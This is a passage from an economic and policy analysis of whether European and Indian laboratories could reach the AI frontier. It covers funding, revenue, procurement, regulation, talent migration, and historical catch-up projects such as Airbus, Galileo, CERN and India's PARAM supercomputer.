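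Low prices are a bigger problem, because they limit what a laboratory could repay. At last spring's rate, Indian consumers spend about 14 rupees (15 US cents) a year per ChatGPT user. To collect $10 billion a year from ChatGPT's 330 million Indian users, an Indian laboratory would have to charge each one $30, about 200 times as much. American companies have made that harder by giving their products away. In November 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a year of its cheapest paid plan for free, and Google's Gemini comes free with many Reliance phone contracts. These companies can afford to lose money in India for years because they earn it elsewhere.

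Indian conglomerates have money for AI. In February 2026 Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, mainly for data centres and the power to run them. Both companies know how to build power plants and obtain land. A data centre is also a less risky investment than a model, which may lose its customers within months, because it earns rent whichever model its tenants prefer. Lending a tenth of the planned data-centre capacity to an Indian laboratory would help it more than all the government's chip subsidies, but neither company has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

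India's public funding for AI is modest. The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget would pay for about eight days of OpenAI's computing. In November 2025 the government also launched a fund of 1 trillion rupees, about $10.5 billion, for private research. The money is new, but the fund provides cheap loans and investments rather than grants, and it must also cover fields such as energy, biotechnology and quantum computing.

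### The EU's €200 billion

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. "Mobilise" here covers both public and private money, including money that nobody has yet agreed to spend.

| Part of the plan | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | €150 billion | Sums that a group of investors said they had earmarked for European AI over five years |
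| Public investment | €50 billion | Existing EU programmes at first, then national money and future budgets |
| EU money for gigafactories from the current budget | €1 billion | Firm, but moved from programmes that already existed |
| National money to match it | at least €1 billion | Firm if the bids succeed, and possibly new |
| EU money for gigafactories from the next budget | €4 billion | Not yet approved |

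The last three rows are part of the public €50 billion. The investors' €150 billion pledge is not binding. It is conditional on simpler rules and includes investments, in any kind of AI business, that they might have made anyway. Much of the EU's initial contribution was relabelled money from research and digital programmes. The national contribution to the gigafactories, about half a per cent of the headline figure, is the public money most likely to be new.

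Emmanuel Macron's announcement the same week of €109 billion for AI in France was more concrete because it came with named investors and projects. But most of the money was for data centres, and the largest single promise came from the United Arab Emirates.

The Commission has proposed €51.5 billion for digital technology in the EU's next seven-year budget, which begins after 2027. If all of it went to one laboratory, it would pay for about 14 months of computing at OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending.

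### Whether customers would pay

Investors and governments need not fund an AI company forever if revenue from customers replaces their money, as it quickly did at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. It earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

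Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of outside money to reach the frontier. Mistral has raised close to €6 billion since 2023, and its position looks much less hopeless compared with that $10 billion than with Anthropic's share sale. But Anthropic reached the frontier when training was much cheaper, and OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone was $20.9 billion.

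Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Financial Times* in February that the company's annualized revenue was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and would pass $1 billion by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic was at $1 billion at the end of 2024. On that forecast, Mistral is about two years behind Anthropic in revenue, a longer lag than its models have.

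OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. Suppose a fifth of this comes from the EU, slightly more than its share of the world economy. A European lab that took 30 per cent of those sales would earn about $6 billion a year, less than a third of the $20 billion the smaller entrant needs. If the market tripled, so would the lab's revenue, but its costs would also triple if it kept pace with the leaders. It could break even only by winning nearly all of the European market, selling widely abroad or spending much less than its rivals.

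Anthropic's third quarter suggests how hard it is to win customers with a weaker model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Blodget (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that sales barely grew within the quarter. Figures from You and Bye support this. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, or $5.4 billion a month, and it averaged only $5.7 billion a month over the whole quarter.

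Mowshowitz partly blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. If customers notice a gap that small between two leaders, a lab seven months behind will struggle to win them on quality. It would have to offer something else, such as open weights or protection against the US cutting off access. The 125 large companies that use Mistral show that some customers will pay for this. But Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year, and 11,900 that each spend more than $100,000.

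Even Anthropic is taking a large risk. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, roughly one and a half times Anthropic's current annual revenue. Most of its customers pay by use and can leave at any time. A European laboratory would have to sign similar but smaller contracts without Anthropic's cash reserves.

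### Governments as customers

Governments could supply some of the missing revenue by preferring home-built AI. Public bodies in the EU buy goods and services worth about €2 trillion a year. If they spent 0.5% of that on one European laboratory's models, the laboratory would earn €10 billion a year, more than half of what the smaller entrant needs. Current purchases are much smaller. In October 2025 the Commission opened a tender for European-controlled cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year. The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026.

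The EU has less legal freedom to prefer its own suppliers than India does. It belongs to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which requires it to treat American bidders equally for many contracts. The agreement has exceptions for national security, and the EU can also set conditions that apply to all bidders but favour local firms, such as requiring that no foreign government can order the service to stop.

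India has not joined the agreement. Under its "Make in India" rules, a supplier with at least 50 per cent local content can win many public contracts even if a foreign bid is up to 20 per cent cheaper, provided it then matches that price. But an Indian model trained and run on American chips may not reach 50 per cent, depending on how officials calculate local content.

Preferences can force a tax office to buy a weaker model, which makes its service worse, and they give a laboratory with guaranteed customers less reason to improve. Governments could limit both problems by paying for results on tests they set themselves and by signing contracts for two or three years rather than ten. They could also pay part of the price in advance, which would help a laboratory more than later revenue because it has to order its chips before it has a model to sell.

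### The fall in AI shares

Private investors became more selective in autumn 2026. Chip shares fell by about a quarter in October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Blodget describes a collapse in the shares of companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres, expecting demand to keep soaring. Rising interest rates also made those debts more expensive.

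Yet Anthropic completed its record share sale in the middle of this. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently still wanted to own shares in a leading laboratory but had become warier of companies that rent out chips.

This is awkward for Mistral, which raised its €3 billion before the worst of the fall and increasingly rents out computing capacity. If rental prices fall, so will the income meant to fund its research, though customers' long-term commitments give it some protection. Sarvam, which had yet to announce the last part of its funding round, would have to raise it in a worse market.

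### Whether regulation is the real obstacle

Many investors blame European rules more than European finance. They point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and to the AI Act. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must normally assess it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Mistral's Large 4 is close to that threshold. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years.

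There is good evidence that such rules can discourage new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million Android apps between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, but the study found that users also lost useful ones.

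Most app developers, however, are far smaller than a frontier laboratory. If complying with the AI Act took 100 specialists at €200,000 each, the €20 million cost would be about 0.1 per cent of the smaller entrant's budget, but about 2 per cent of the revenue Mistral expects. The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so it does not put a European laboratory at a disadvantage in its home market. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, before Mistral's two largest funding rounds.

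Lighter rules are evidently not enough to attract investment on the American scale. Britain, a rough comparison for the EU, has no equivalent of the AI Act, although it kept most of the GDPR. Its AI companies raised about $4.5 billion in 2024, while American ones raised $109 billion, three times as much relative to the size of each economy. India has no AI Act either and attracts even less investment.

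The economists Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste think employment law matters more than technology law. Most risky projects fail, and when one does, a large company in France or Germany may have to pay its staff for far longer than an American company would. This makes a project with a one-in-five chance of success much less attractive. The argument applies less to Mistral, whose researchers could find new jobs within weeks, than to large employers such as Siemens or SAP. Those two are among the few European companies that might have paid for their own frontier laboratory, and they would need to hire hundreds of people for a project they might have to close.

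## Talent: who is trained, who leaves and who returns

A company hiring hundreds of people for a frontier laboratory would find plenty of applicants in Europe and India, but few would have trained a very large model. Headline figures on AI talent rarely show this shortage, because they count those few together with a huge number of software engineers and a smaller number of researchers.

### Who counts as AI talent

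*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, sorts 1.6 million AI workers into three groups, based on public professional profiles from September 2025. Software and data professionals write programs or analyse data with basic statistical methods. AI researchers and engineers develop, apply or study deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models. The third group knows something about AI but works in other kinds of jobs. A language model did the sorting and classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly, which is accurate enough for national totals but not for small differences.

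On this count, Germany has more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers and more than 75,000 software and data professionals. Bengaluru has over 207,000 AI workers, more than twice as many as any American city, though most are probably software and data professionals. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India also produces more bachelor's graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, but not more PhDs.

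The category of AI researchers and engineers includes people who adapt image-recognition models for factories. Far fewer people have run a training project on tens of thousands of chips. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems. Eight people in the industry gave Reuters estimates ranging from a few dozen to about a thousand, in a 2025 report carried by ARY News.

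A new laboratory needs many software engineers, and the EU has more of them than it has vacancies. Advanced AI engineers are scarcer. Negele and colleagues cite fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy. But a laboratory can train good researchers on the job. It would struggle most without a few people who have already run very large projects, because mistakes in that role would do the most damage.

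### What papers leave out

A laboratory can afford only a few big pre-training runs a year. Before each one, engineers have to choose which of many proposed changes to include, without knowing whether they will work together at full scale. If the loss suddenly jumps during the run, they have to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier copy of the model. Published papers describe the recipe that finally worked, but seldom the failed runs that taught the engineers what to do.

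Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs. It concludes that a company can easily add people to collect data and write tests, but not to make the final decisions on a model's design and data. Successful companies therefore keep this core team small as they grow. Others do a lot of good small-scale research but never combine it into a leading model.

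The same article gives a rare account of a mid-sized project, Tülu 3, in which the American non-profit Ai2 post-trained Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. More than 20 authors worked on it for about four months in 2024, using 100 to 600 chips at a time and testing about 1,000 model versions. About 80 per cent of their experiments used the smallest model, because its results usually carried over to larger ones. Once Ai2 published the method, two to four engineers could have applied it.

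With good documentation, a follower can therefore do without most of the staff the original developer needed. But the leading laboratories now publish less. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some of its generative AI papers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. A follower has to hire someone who knows the unpublished methods, or use time and chips to rediscover them.

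### Where leading researchers work

No public data set tracks the few hundred people with frontier experience. The closest substitute is authorship at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which accepts about a quarter of the papers submitted. The Economist analysed the December 2025 conference, counting lead authors by workplace across roughly 5,760 papers and tracing the education of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600.

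A much broader count comes from the British data company Zeki, which looks for anyone outside China who has produced visible AI work, such as a paper, a data set or a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Zeki's totals.

| Place of work | Lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 | Share of lead authors | AI authors and inventors, Zeki, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 37% | not covered |
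| United States | 1,810 | 31% | 220,520 |
| EU | about 550 | 10% | about 120,500 in eight member states |
| Germany | 210 | 4% | 48,520 |
| France | 103 | 2% | 18,820 |
| India | 28 | 0.5% | 50,460 |

Zeki counts slightly more AI authors and inventors in India than in Germany, but India has less than a seventh as many lead authors at NeurIPS. India has one lead author for every 1,800 people in Zeki's count, compared with one for every 230 in Germany and one for every 120 in the United States. Part of the reason is that about 19 per cent of India's authors and inventors have a PhD, compared with 42 per cent of America's.

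NeurIPS papers are an imperfect measure of talent because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while engineers at OpenAI, Mistral and Sarvam may publish little of their best work. The papers are a better indicator of a country's supply of future researchers than of how many people could run a large training project now.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a sample of 675 authors from the same conference in 2019. Of these, 59 per cent worked at American institutions, 11 per cent at Chinese ones and 10 per cent at European ones. About 17 per cent had done their first degree in Europe, so Europe was training more leading researchers than it employed. The counts use slightly different methods, but China has clearly taken much of America's share since then, while Europe's has barely changed.

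### Why people leave

The pay gap is large at every level and widest at the top. ARY News reports that top engineers at big American technology companies earn an average of $281,000 a year in salary and $261,000 in shares, and that DeepMind has offered leading researchers $20 million a year. A few people have received far more. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. By comparison, a researcher with a new doctorate at a German university earns roughly €60,000 a year.

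Interface quotes a median salary of $12,000 a year for software professionals in India, compared with $131,450 in the United States. The gap in living standards is smaller, since rent and services are much cheaper in India, and a company such as Sarvam has to pay its best researchers many times the median. But the state government of Karnataka uses the low figure to attract foreign employers, even though low pay gives ambitious engineers a reason to leave.

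Shares can matter more than salary, and tax rules affect what they are worth. Suppose an engineer uses an option to buy start-up shares worth €1 million for almost nothing. If the state taxes the gain as income at 45 per cent, the engineer owes about €450,000 before selling any shares, and there may be no buyer. France avoids this for one type of start-up option by taxing the gain when the employee sells the shares. Germany and India let employees of some young companies delay the tax. American employees can face early tax bills too, but OpenAI has repeatedly arranged for its staff to raise cash by selling shares to investors.

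Researchers also leave for better access to chips. Interconnects advises against trying to build leading models of more than 7 billion parameters with fewer than 500 H100s, and few university groups have nearly that many. A researcher who waits two weeks for a result that would take a day at Anthropic learns more slowly. The best researchers also tend to work where the chips are, which gives others another reason to leave.

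Visa barriers mostly keep people where they are. Delays may keep an Indian engineer in Bengaluru instead of the United States, but they may also stop that engineer from joining Mistral in France. French visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9 per cent in 2025, according to Interface.

### Whether money and chips would bring them back

A laboratory with enough capital can buy chips and offer good salaries. Its shares also become more attractive, and the first good hires draw in others. The AI researcher David Silver left DeepMind to found the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Investors were evidently willing to fund ambitious research in Europe when they trusted the person in charge.

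But DeepMind shows that money and chips are not enough to keep researchers and engineers. It has Google's income and about as many chips as OpenAI. Yet Zeki found that it now hires about two researchers or engineers for each one who leaves, down from twelve in 2023. Current and former staff told Nolan about low morale, doubts about Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some had joined to do open-ended science and disliked working on products.

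Meta paid more than almost any other company, yet in 2025 it hired only three people for each one who left, while Anthropic hired 22 for each departure. The comparison favors Anthropic because a young, fast-growing company has few employees who could leave. Still, high pay did not make Meta the place where most researchers wanted to stay.

To attract researchers, a European or Indian laboratory would need a believable plan as well as a budget. It could offer freedom to publish, a senior role earlier in a career, or the chance to build something at home. Governments would still have to fix visas and the taxation of stock options, which no laboratory can change by spending more.

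### What has changed in the United States

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee is about three-quarters of the median annual software salary in the US, but less than a fifth of what a top engineer at a big technology company earns. It will therefore discourage companies from bringing over ordinary programmers far more than leading AI researchers.

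Restrictions on students may matter more in the long run. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46 per cent in a year. Some of the students who did not come would have gone on to doctorates and then to American laboratories. Germany has gained from the change, with Indian enrolment up by nearly 20 per cent. The EU and India are partly competing for the same people, since Indian-trained staff now make up 8.3 per cent of the EU's AI workforce.

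More AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, according to Interface. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that the underlying figures cover tech workers in general and that the margin is very small. Moves have slowed in both directions, but moves to the United States have slowed more. Europe is mainly losing fewer people, which helps but is not enough by itself to staff a frontier laboratory.

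The national figures in the same data are hard to believe. They imply that in one year the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65 per cent in Germany and fell by 45 per cent in France, even though Mistral was expanding in Paris. Science|Business cautions that some of the swings may come from the method, which relies on public sources and LinkedIn profiles. The consultancy BCG, however, found gains for France in every category of talent it tracks.

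Zeki also finds that migration to America has slowed. Net arrivals of AI authors and inventors in the US, measured as a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. India's net loss was 17. If these are monthly averages, India now loses about 200 such people a year, a small share of its 50,000. Its larger problem is the people who left earlier. Zeki's 2025 study, as described by DIGIT, found that 44 per cent of India's top AI talent lived abroad, although new graduates were increasingly staying.

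The June 2026 order gave foreign employees of American laboratories another reason to worry, since those at Anthropic would have needed a licence to use models they had helped to build. No public figures show that staff left because of it, and several DeepMind researchers joined Anthropic that summer. A similar but permanent rule could have a much larger effect, because foreign workers make up 67 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions. A European or Indian laboratory with chips ready could suddenly receive many experienced applicants.

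### Who has come back

The best evidence on return concerns Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 who had worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there six years later. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. In the 2019 sample, about 44 researchers at American institutions came from India and about the same number from Europe. If they returned at the Chinese rate, India and Europe would each get back four or five, and how much that helped would depend heavily on who they were.

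China has also done well without returnees. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China. They had learned by building several generations of models together. India is trying to train more of its own researchers. The IndiaAI Mission supports 500 doctoral students, but a student who starts now won't be ready until about 2030.

Government recruitment schemes have mostly brought in small numbers of academics:

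| Scheme | What it offers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Europe, EU | Research grants and fellowships in all fields | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 |
| Safe Place for Science, Aix-Marseille University | Posts for researchers leaving the US, in all fields | about 300 applicants for some 20 posts |
| Humboldt Professorships for AI, Germany | Up to €5 million each over five years | up to 30 additional posts from 2020 |
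| VAIBHAV, India | Visits of one or two months a year by Indian scientists abroad | about two dozen fellows in the first round |

These schemes may strengthen universities, but they are poorly suited to hiring someone who runs training at OpenAI. A Humboldt professor gets about €1 million a year for a whole research group, a twentieth of what DeepMind has offered one person, and VAIBHAV fellows keep their jobs abroad.

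Companies have done more to attract talent. Zeki names Mistral and Anthropic as the main gainers from DeepMind's decline in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Sarvam is among the companies gaining ground in Asia. Sarvam's founders, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, earned their doctorates in the United States and Switzerland respectively and later returned to India. Yann LeCun, who spent most of his career in America, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is based in Paris. AMI Labs is developing an alternative to language models, so it may help France without producing a competitor to GPT-6.

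### Working at home for an American laboratory

Many researchers have been able to work for American companies without emigrating, because the companies opened offices near them. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Paris, Munich and Zurich. Zurich is outside the EU, but many EU citizens work there. Anthropic also has an office in Bengaluru, where multinationals run more than 880 technology centres. Some of the two companies' offices mainly serve customers, while others do research.

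The local offices of foreign AI companies can be excellent training grounds. Mistral's founders worked in Paris for DeepMind and Meta, and Meta's Paris researchers helped build the first Llama model. No French company could have given the founders that experience at the time. An Indian engineer who helps run experiments for an American laboratory in Bengaluru may likewise found a company there later.

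American companies' European offices also compete with local developers for staff. Google DeepMind made 49 per cent of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, though its share has since fallen to 18.6 per cent. Staff who leave these offices may go to another American employer. OpenAI started its Zurich office in late 2024 with three researchers from DeepMind, and Meta hired all three the following year.

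The host government gets taxes and a pool of skilled people, but the parent company owns the models and can close the office. Former employees also cannot always join a local rival immediately. In Germany, a non-compete agreement can keep someone from working for a competitor for up to two years if the employer pays at least half of the person's former earnings. California bans such agreements, and Indian courts rarely enforce them once a job has ended. A European government that wanted more companies like Mistral could shorten these waiting periods at little cost.

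### How many experienced people a laboratory needs

Small teams have built very good models, as the numbers that developers disclose suggest.

| Model or company | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | 18 | Authors of the paper |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 18 core contributors, about 200 in all | Authors of the paper |
| MiniMax, September 2025 | about 385 | All staff, roughly three-quarters of them in R&D |
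| GPT-5, August 2025 | 483 | Contributors, including marketing, design and leadership |

Mistral 7B was small and never near the frontier, whereas R1 and MiniMax's models came within months of it. Author lists can leave out people who keep the chips running or label data, and GPT-5 also relied on years of work by others at OpenAI. Given these limits, a credible programme probably needs 200 to 300 researchers and engineers. Perhaps 20 to 40 of them should have run large projects before, enough to lead pre-training, data, reinforcement learning and the computing system, and to cover for colleagues who leave. AI assistants may reduce the total, but people will still have to make the final decisions.

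Europe and India could easily find the 300 people needed, who would make up less than 2 per cent of Germany's AI researchers and engineers, or 0.6 per cent of India's AI authors and inventors. Experienced leaders are scarce, but a well-funded European laboratory could afford them. Thirty leaders at $20 million a year each would cost $600 million a year, or 3 per cent of the $20 billion a year that the smaller entrant needs. For India, a single year at that cost would use up more than half of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, so it would have to hire fewer of these leaders and let its own engineers learn from repeated training runs, as DeepSeek did.

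Mistral has engineers who have trained a trillion-parameter model, while Sarvam's largest run used less than a tenth as much computing. Neither company has trained a model on 100,000 chips, the size of one planned gigafactory. Their engineers could learn to do this on the first machine of that size, but some early runs would probably fail, and a government that had paid for the computing time would have to accept those failures.

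## What earlier attempts to catch up show

European and Indian governments have funded expensive failures in aircraft, satellites, rockets and computers. Some of those programmes later succeeded, and people on every side of the AI debate cite them. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) urge middle powers to build AI together, much as Europeans built airliners. In *Why the Airbus Model Won’t Work for European Digital Policy*, Kilcoyne (2025) calls that analogy unproven for AI, chips and cloud computing.

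### What makes a case comparable

An old case helps to judge frontier AI only if the conditions were similar. Five of them matter most:

- how fast the leaders improved while the follower was catching up
- whether the follower paid most of the cost once, or more for each generation
- whether anyone had promised to buy the result
- whether a foreign government could withhold a part the project needed
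- whether one manager or body could take decisions, or every partner had a veto.

Frontier AI does badly on the first four. The leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, costs rise almost as fast, most customers can leave at any time, and American companies design the chips. The fifth depends on who builds the model, because Mistral's managers can change course in a day, which a group of governments cannot do.

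*Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (Nouveau, 2026) compares several European projects and finds that partners cooperate more easily across borders if they contribute different skills, if none has a better offer elsewhere, and if each expects a fair share of the benefits.

### Airbus

In 1967 the French, German and British governments agreed to pay the full cost of developing a European airliner. Airbus began as a consortium in 1970 and delivered its first aircraft in 1974. According to Kingsley-Jones, it still had less than 30 per cent of deliveries in 1994. It drew level with Boeing in orders in 1998 and first delivered more aircraft in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing had delivered some 1,500 737s when production of Airbus's competing A320 began in 1988, and that the A320 family overtook the 737 in total deliveries only in 2025,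 37 years later.

Governments supported Airbus mainly through launch aid, a loan towards the cost of developing a new aircraft. Airbus repays it from sales, so the governments lose money if the aircraft sells badly. *Actionable subsidies found by the WTO Panels (in billions)*, a tally by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), puts launch aid at $14.9 billion and all European subsidies at $20.1 billion or more. Airbus (2019) objects that it repays the loans with interest. Even on the American figures, four decades of support cost about as much as five months of OpenAI's computing in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

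Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* gives much of the credit for Airbus's success to Roger Béteille, who ran its first aircraft programme. He asked airlines what they wanted, and dropped the 300-seat design when Air France and Lufthansa preferred a smaller aircraft. The smaller aircraft could use a cheaper American engine instead of one from Rolls-Royce. Britain left the project in response and later returned with a smaller stake. American parts made up about a third of the aircraft's value, more than any European country's share, and Airbus salesmen emphasised this in the US.

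Airbus is therefore a poor model for self-sufficiency. The US government could have withheld the engines, but American companies profited from every sale. Airbus also had some luck with its rivals. Lockheed lost billions of dollars on one airliner and left the market, and Boeing later damaged its own reputation by cutting costs.

### Galileo and the price of sharing out the work

The American military runs the GPS satellites and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. The EU began Galileo in 1999 to give Europe its own navigation system. It planned to spend €3.3 billion and start full operations in 2008, but the first services came in December 2016. According to ITS International, French auditors later put the total at $11 billion and expected completion in 2021. In December 2025 the first generation of satellites still needed two more launches, according to ESA's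 *Galileo’s first Ariane 6 launch strengthens European resilience*.

Private investors were supposed to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. They would have had to earn the money back from users who already got GPS for free, and talks with them collapsed in 2007. The Commission hopes for the same split between private and public money in its AI gigafactories, which have a better chance of finding paying customers because nobody gives computing away on that scale.

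Workshare rules made Galileo's problems worse. The European Space Agency, which managed the technical work, normally gives each member state's companies contracts roughly in proportion to what that state pays in. This helps persuade parliaments to pay, but it means the agency can't simply choose the best bidder. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme’s Development and Validation Phase* (2009) cites agency reports that "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints" drove the choice of subcontractors. Governments negotiated where the main contractor would have its headquarters. The companies also agreed to cross-install German-based and Italian-based systems in two identical control centres, where one centre and a backup would have been enough. The auditors put the cost of that agreement and a related delay at €103 million. The whole development phase ran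 five years late, and its cost rose from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion.

Workshare rules often harm a project's timetable more than its budget. Suppose a project needs ten components, and the best supplier of each charges €100 million and has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time. If workshare rules move three components to companies that charge 25 per cent more and have a 70 per cent chance of delivering on time, the total cost rises by only 7.5 per cent. But the project has to wait for the last component, and the chance that all ten arrive on time falls from 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) to 16 per cent (0.9⁷ × 0.7³).

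Airbus shared out work too, and the partners quarrelled over jobs in its early years. But French factories always made the cockpits and British ones the wings, so each country became good at its part. Béteille's team could also settle disputes. The Franco-German-Spanish fighter programme FCAS had no one who could do this, and Dassault and Airbus argued for years over who would lead it and how to divide the work. By June 2026 the programme had collapsed and Airbus was leading a German-backed replacement, according to Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026).

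China joined the EU's Galileo satellite navigation project as a partner in 2003, then decided to build its own system, BeiDou, which it completed in 2020. Chinese and European engineers were working on the same slow-moving technology, but China had a single government to make decisions and pay for the work.

Galileo became a good system that billions of phones can use, but it also shows how dependence can move from one part of a project to another. DW reports that after 2018 the EU had no European rocket available for new Galileo satellites, so it used Russian rockets until the invasion of Ukraine and then American ones. The European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2024) records that the EU had to sign a security agreement with Washington to launch from US territory. The satellites already in orbit kept working, much as installed chips would during an embargo.

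### CERN and a new European laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to share particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Members pay according to national income, and the director-general runs the laboratory on their behalf. CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, started up in 2008 and is still the most powerful in the world. CERN benefited when the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993.

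The comparison between CERN and AI holds for the first purchase, since both need expensive equipment that countries can buy together, but not for the spending that follows. A collider can lead its field for twenty years, while a data centre needs new chips after about five. CERN's entire annual budget, about 1.3 billion Swiss francs, would pay for less than two weeks of OpenAI's computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also finds the analogy seriously flawed and drops the CERN label. It proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would leave Europe dependent on the US.

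Seven European countries are about to test a smaller version of the idea with the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory they launched on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the lab will combine public computing time with €800 million in private pledges over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Spent in a single year, €1 billion would buy about eight days of OpenAI's computing. That could pay for good research on new methods, but it is not enough to reach the frontier by the usual route.

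### Unidata, Quaero and Eurotra

France began its own computer programme in 1966, after the United States refused to export powerful computers to the French nuclear weapons laboratory. The government created a company, CII, which joined with Philips and Siemens in 1973 to form Unidata and challenge IBM. According to Works in Progress, the partners pushed their own designs and duplicated one another's engineering. Unidata collapsed within two years. The French government then merged CII with a company part-owned by the American firm Honeywell. The government had a better offer outside Unidata, which is one of the conditions Nouveau identifies.

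The French and German leaders announced Quaero, a European rival to Google's search engine, in 2005. The Commission approved France's €99 million subsidy almost three years later. Google spent $2.8 billion on research and development that year. By then, the German partners had left to start their own project, and Quaero had become a broad research programme on searching images and sound. It ended in 2013 without producing a competitor to Google.

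An older project, Eurotra, is closer to AI. From 1978 to 1992 the European Commission funded teams across the member states to write grammatical rules for automatic translation, with each team mainly handling its own language. The project trained many linguists but never produced a system that the Commission's translators could use. Around 1990, researchers at IBM showed that a computer could learn to translate by analysing large collections of translated text, and the field gradually abandoned handwritten rules. Switching methods would have been hard for Eurotra because its organisers had firmly divided the work around writing rules.

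### Machines India built after a refusal

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a Cray supercomputer from the United States. American officials feared that it could help design weapons, and allowed only the sale of a less powerful model for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a centre, C-DAC, with about 300 million rupees and three years to build an alternative. Its engineers connected many cheap British processors, which export controls did not cover, and divided each calculation among them. They showed a prototype in 1990 and finished the first machine, PARAM 8000, in 1991.

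PARAM is an encouraging precedent for getting around a shortage of the best chips, but India found it harder to keep up. In 2007 the Tata group's EKA, built from American processors, ranked fourth among the world's supercomputers. By November 2025 AIRAWAT, then India's leading machine, ranked 188th. India had the skills to get near the top, but it did not keep buying bigger machines as fast as the leaders did.

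The cryogenic engine took longer. It burns hydrogen and oxygen, stored as liquids at very low temperatures, and gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other types. In 1991 India agreed to buy engines from Russia and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could help build missiles and imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies. In 1993 Russia cancelled the technology transfer but sold India seven finished engines.

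Indian engineers began developing their own engine in 1994. It failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. In the meantime, India launched satellites with the Russian engines, so it did not have to wait twenty years for a working rocket. European or Indian companies could use downloaded models in the same way while they developed their own, but a model becomes outdated much faster than a rocket engine.

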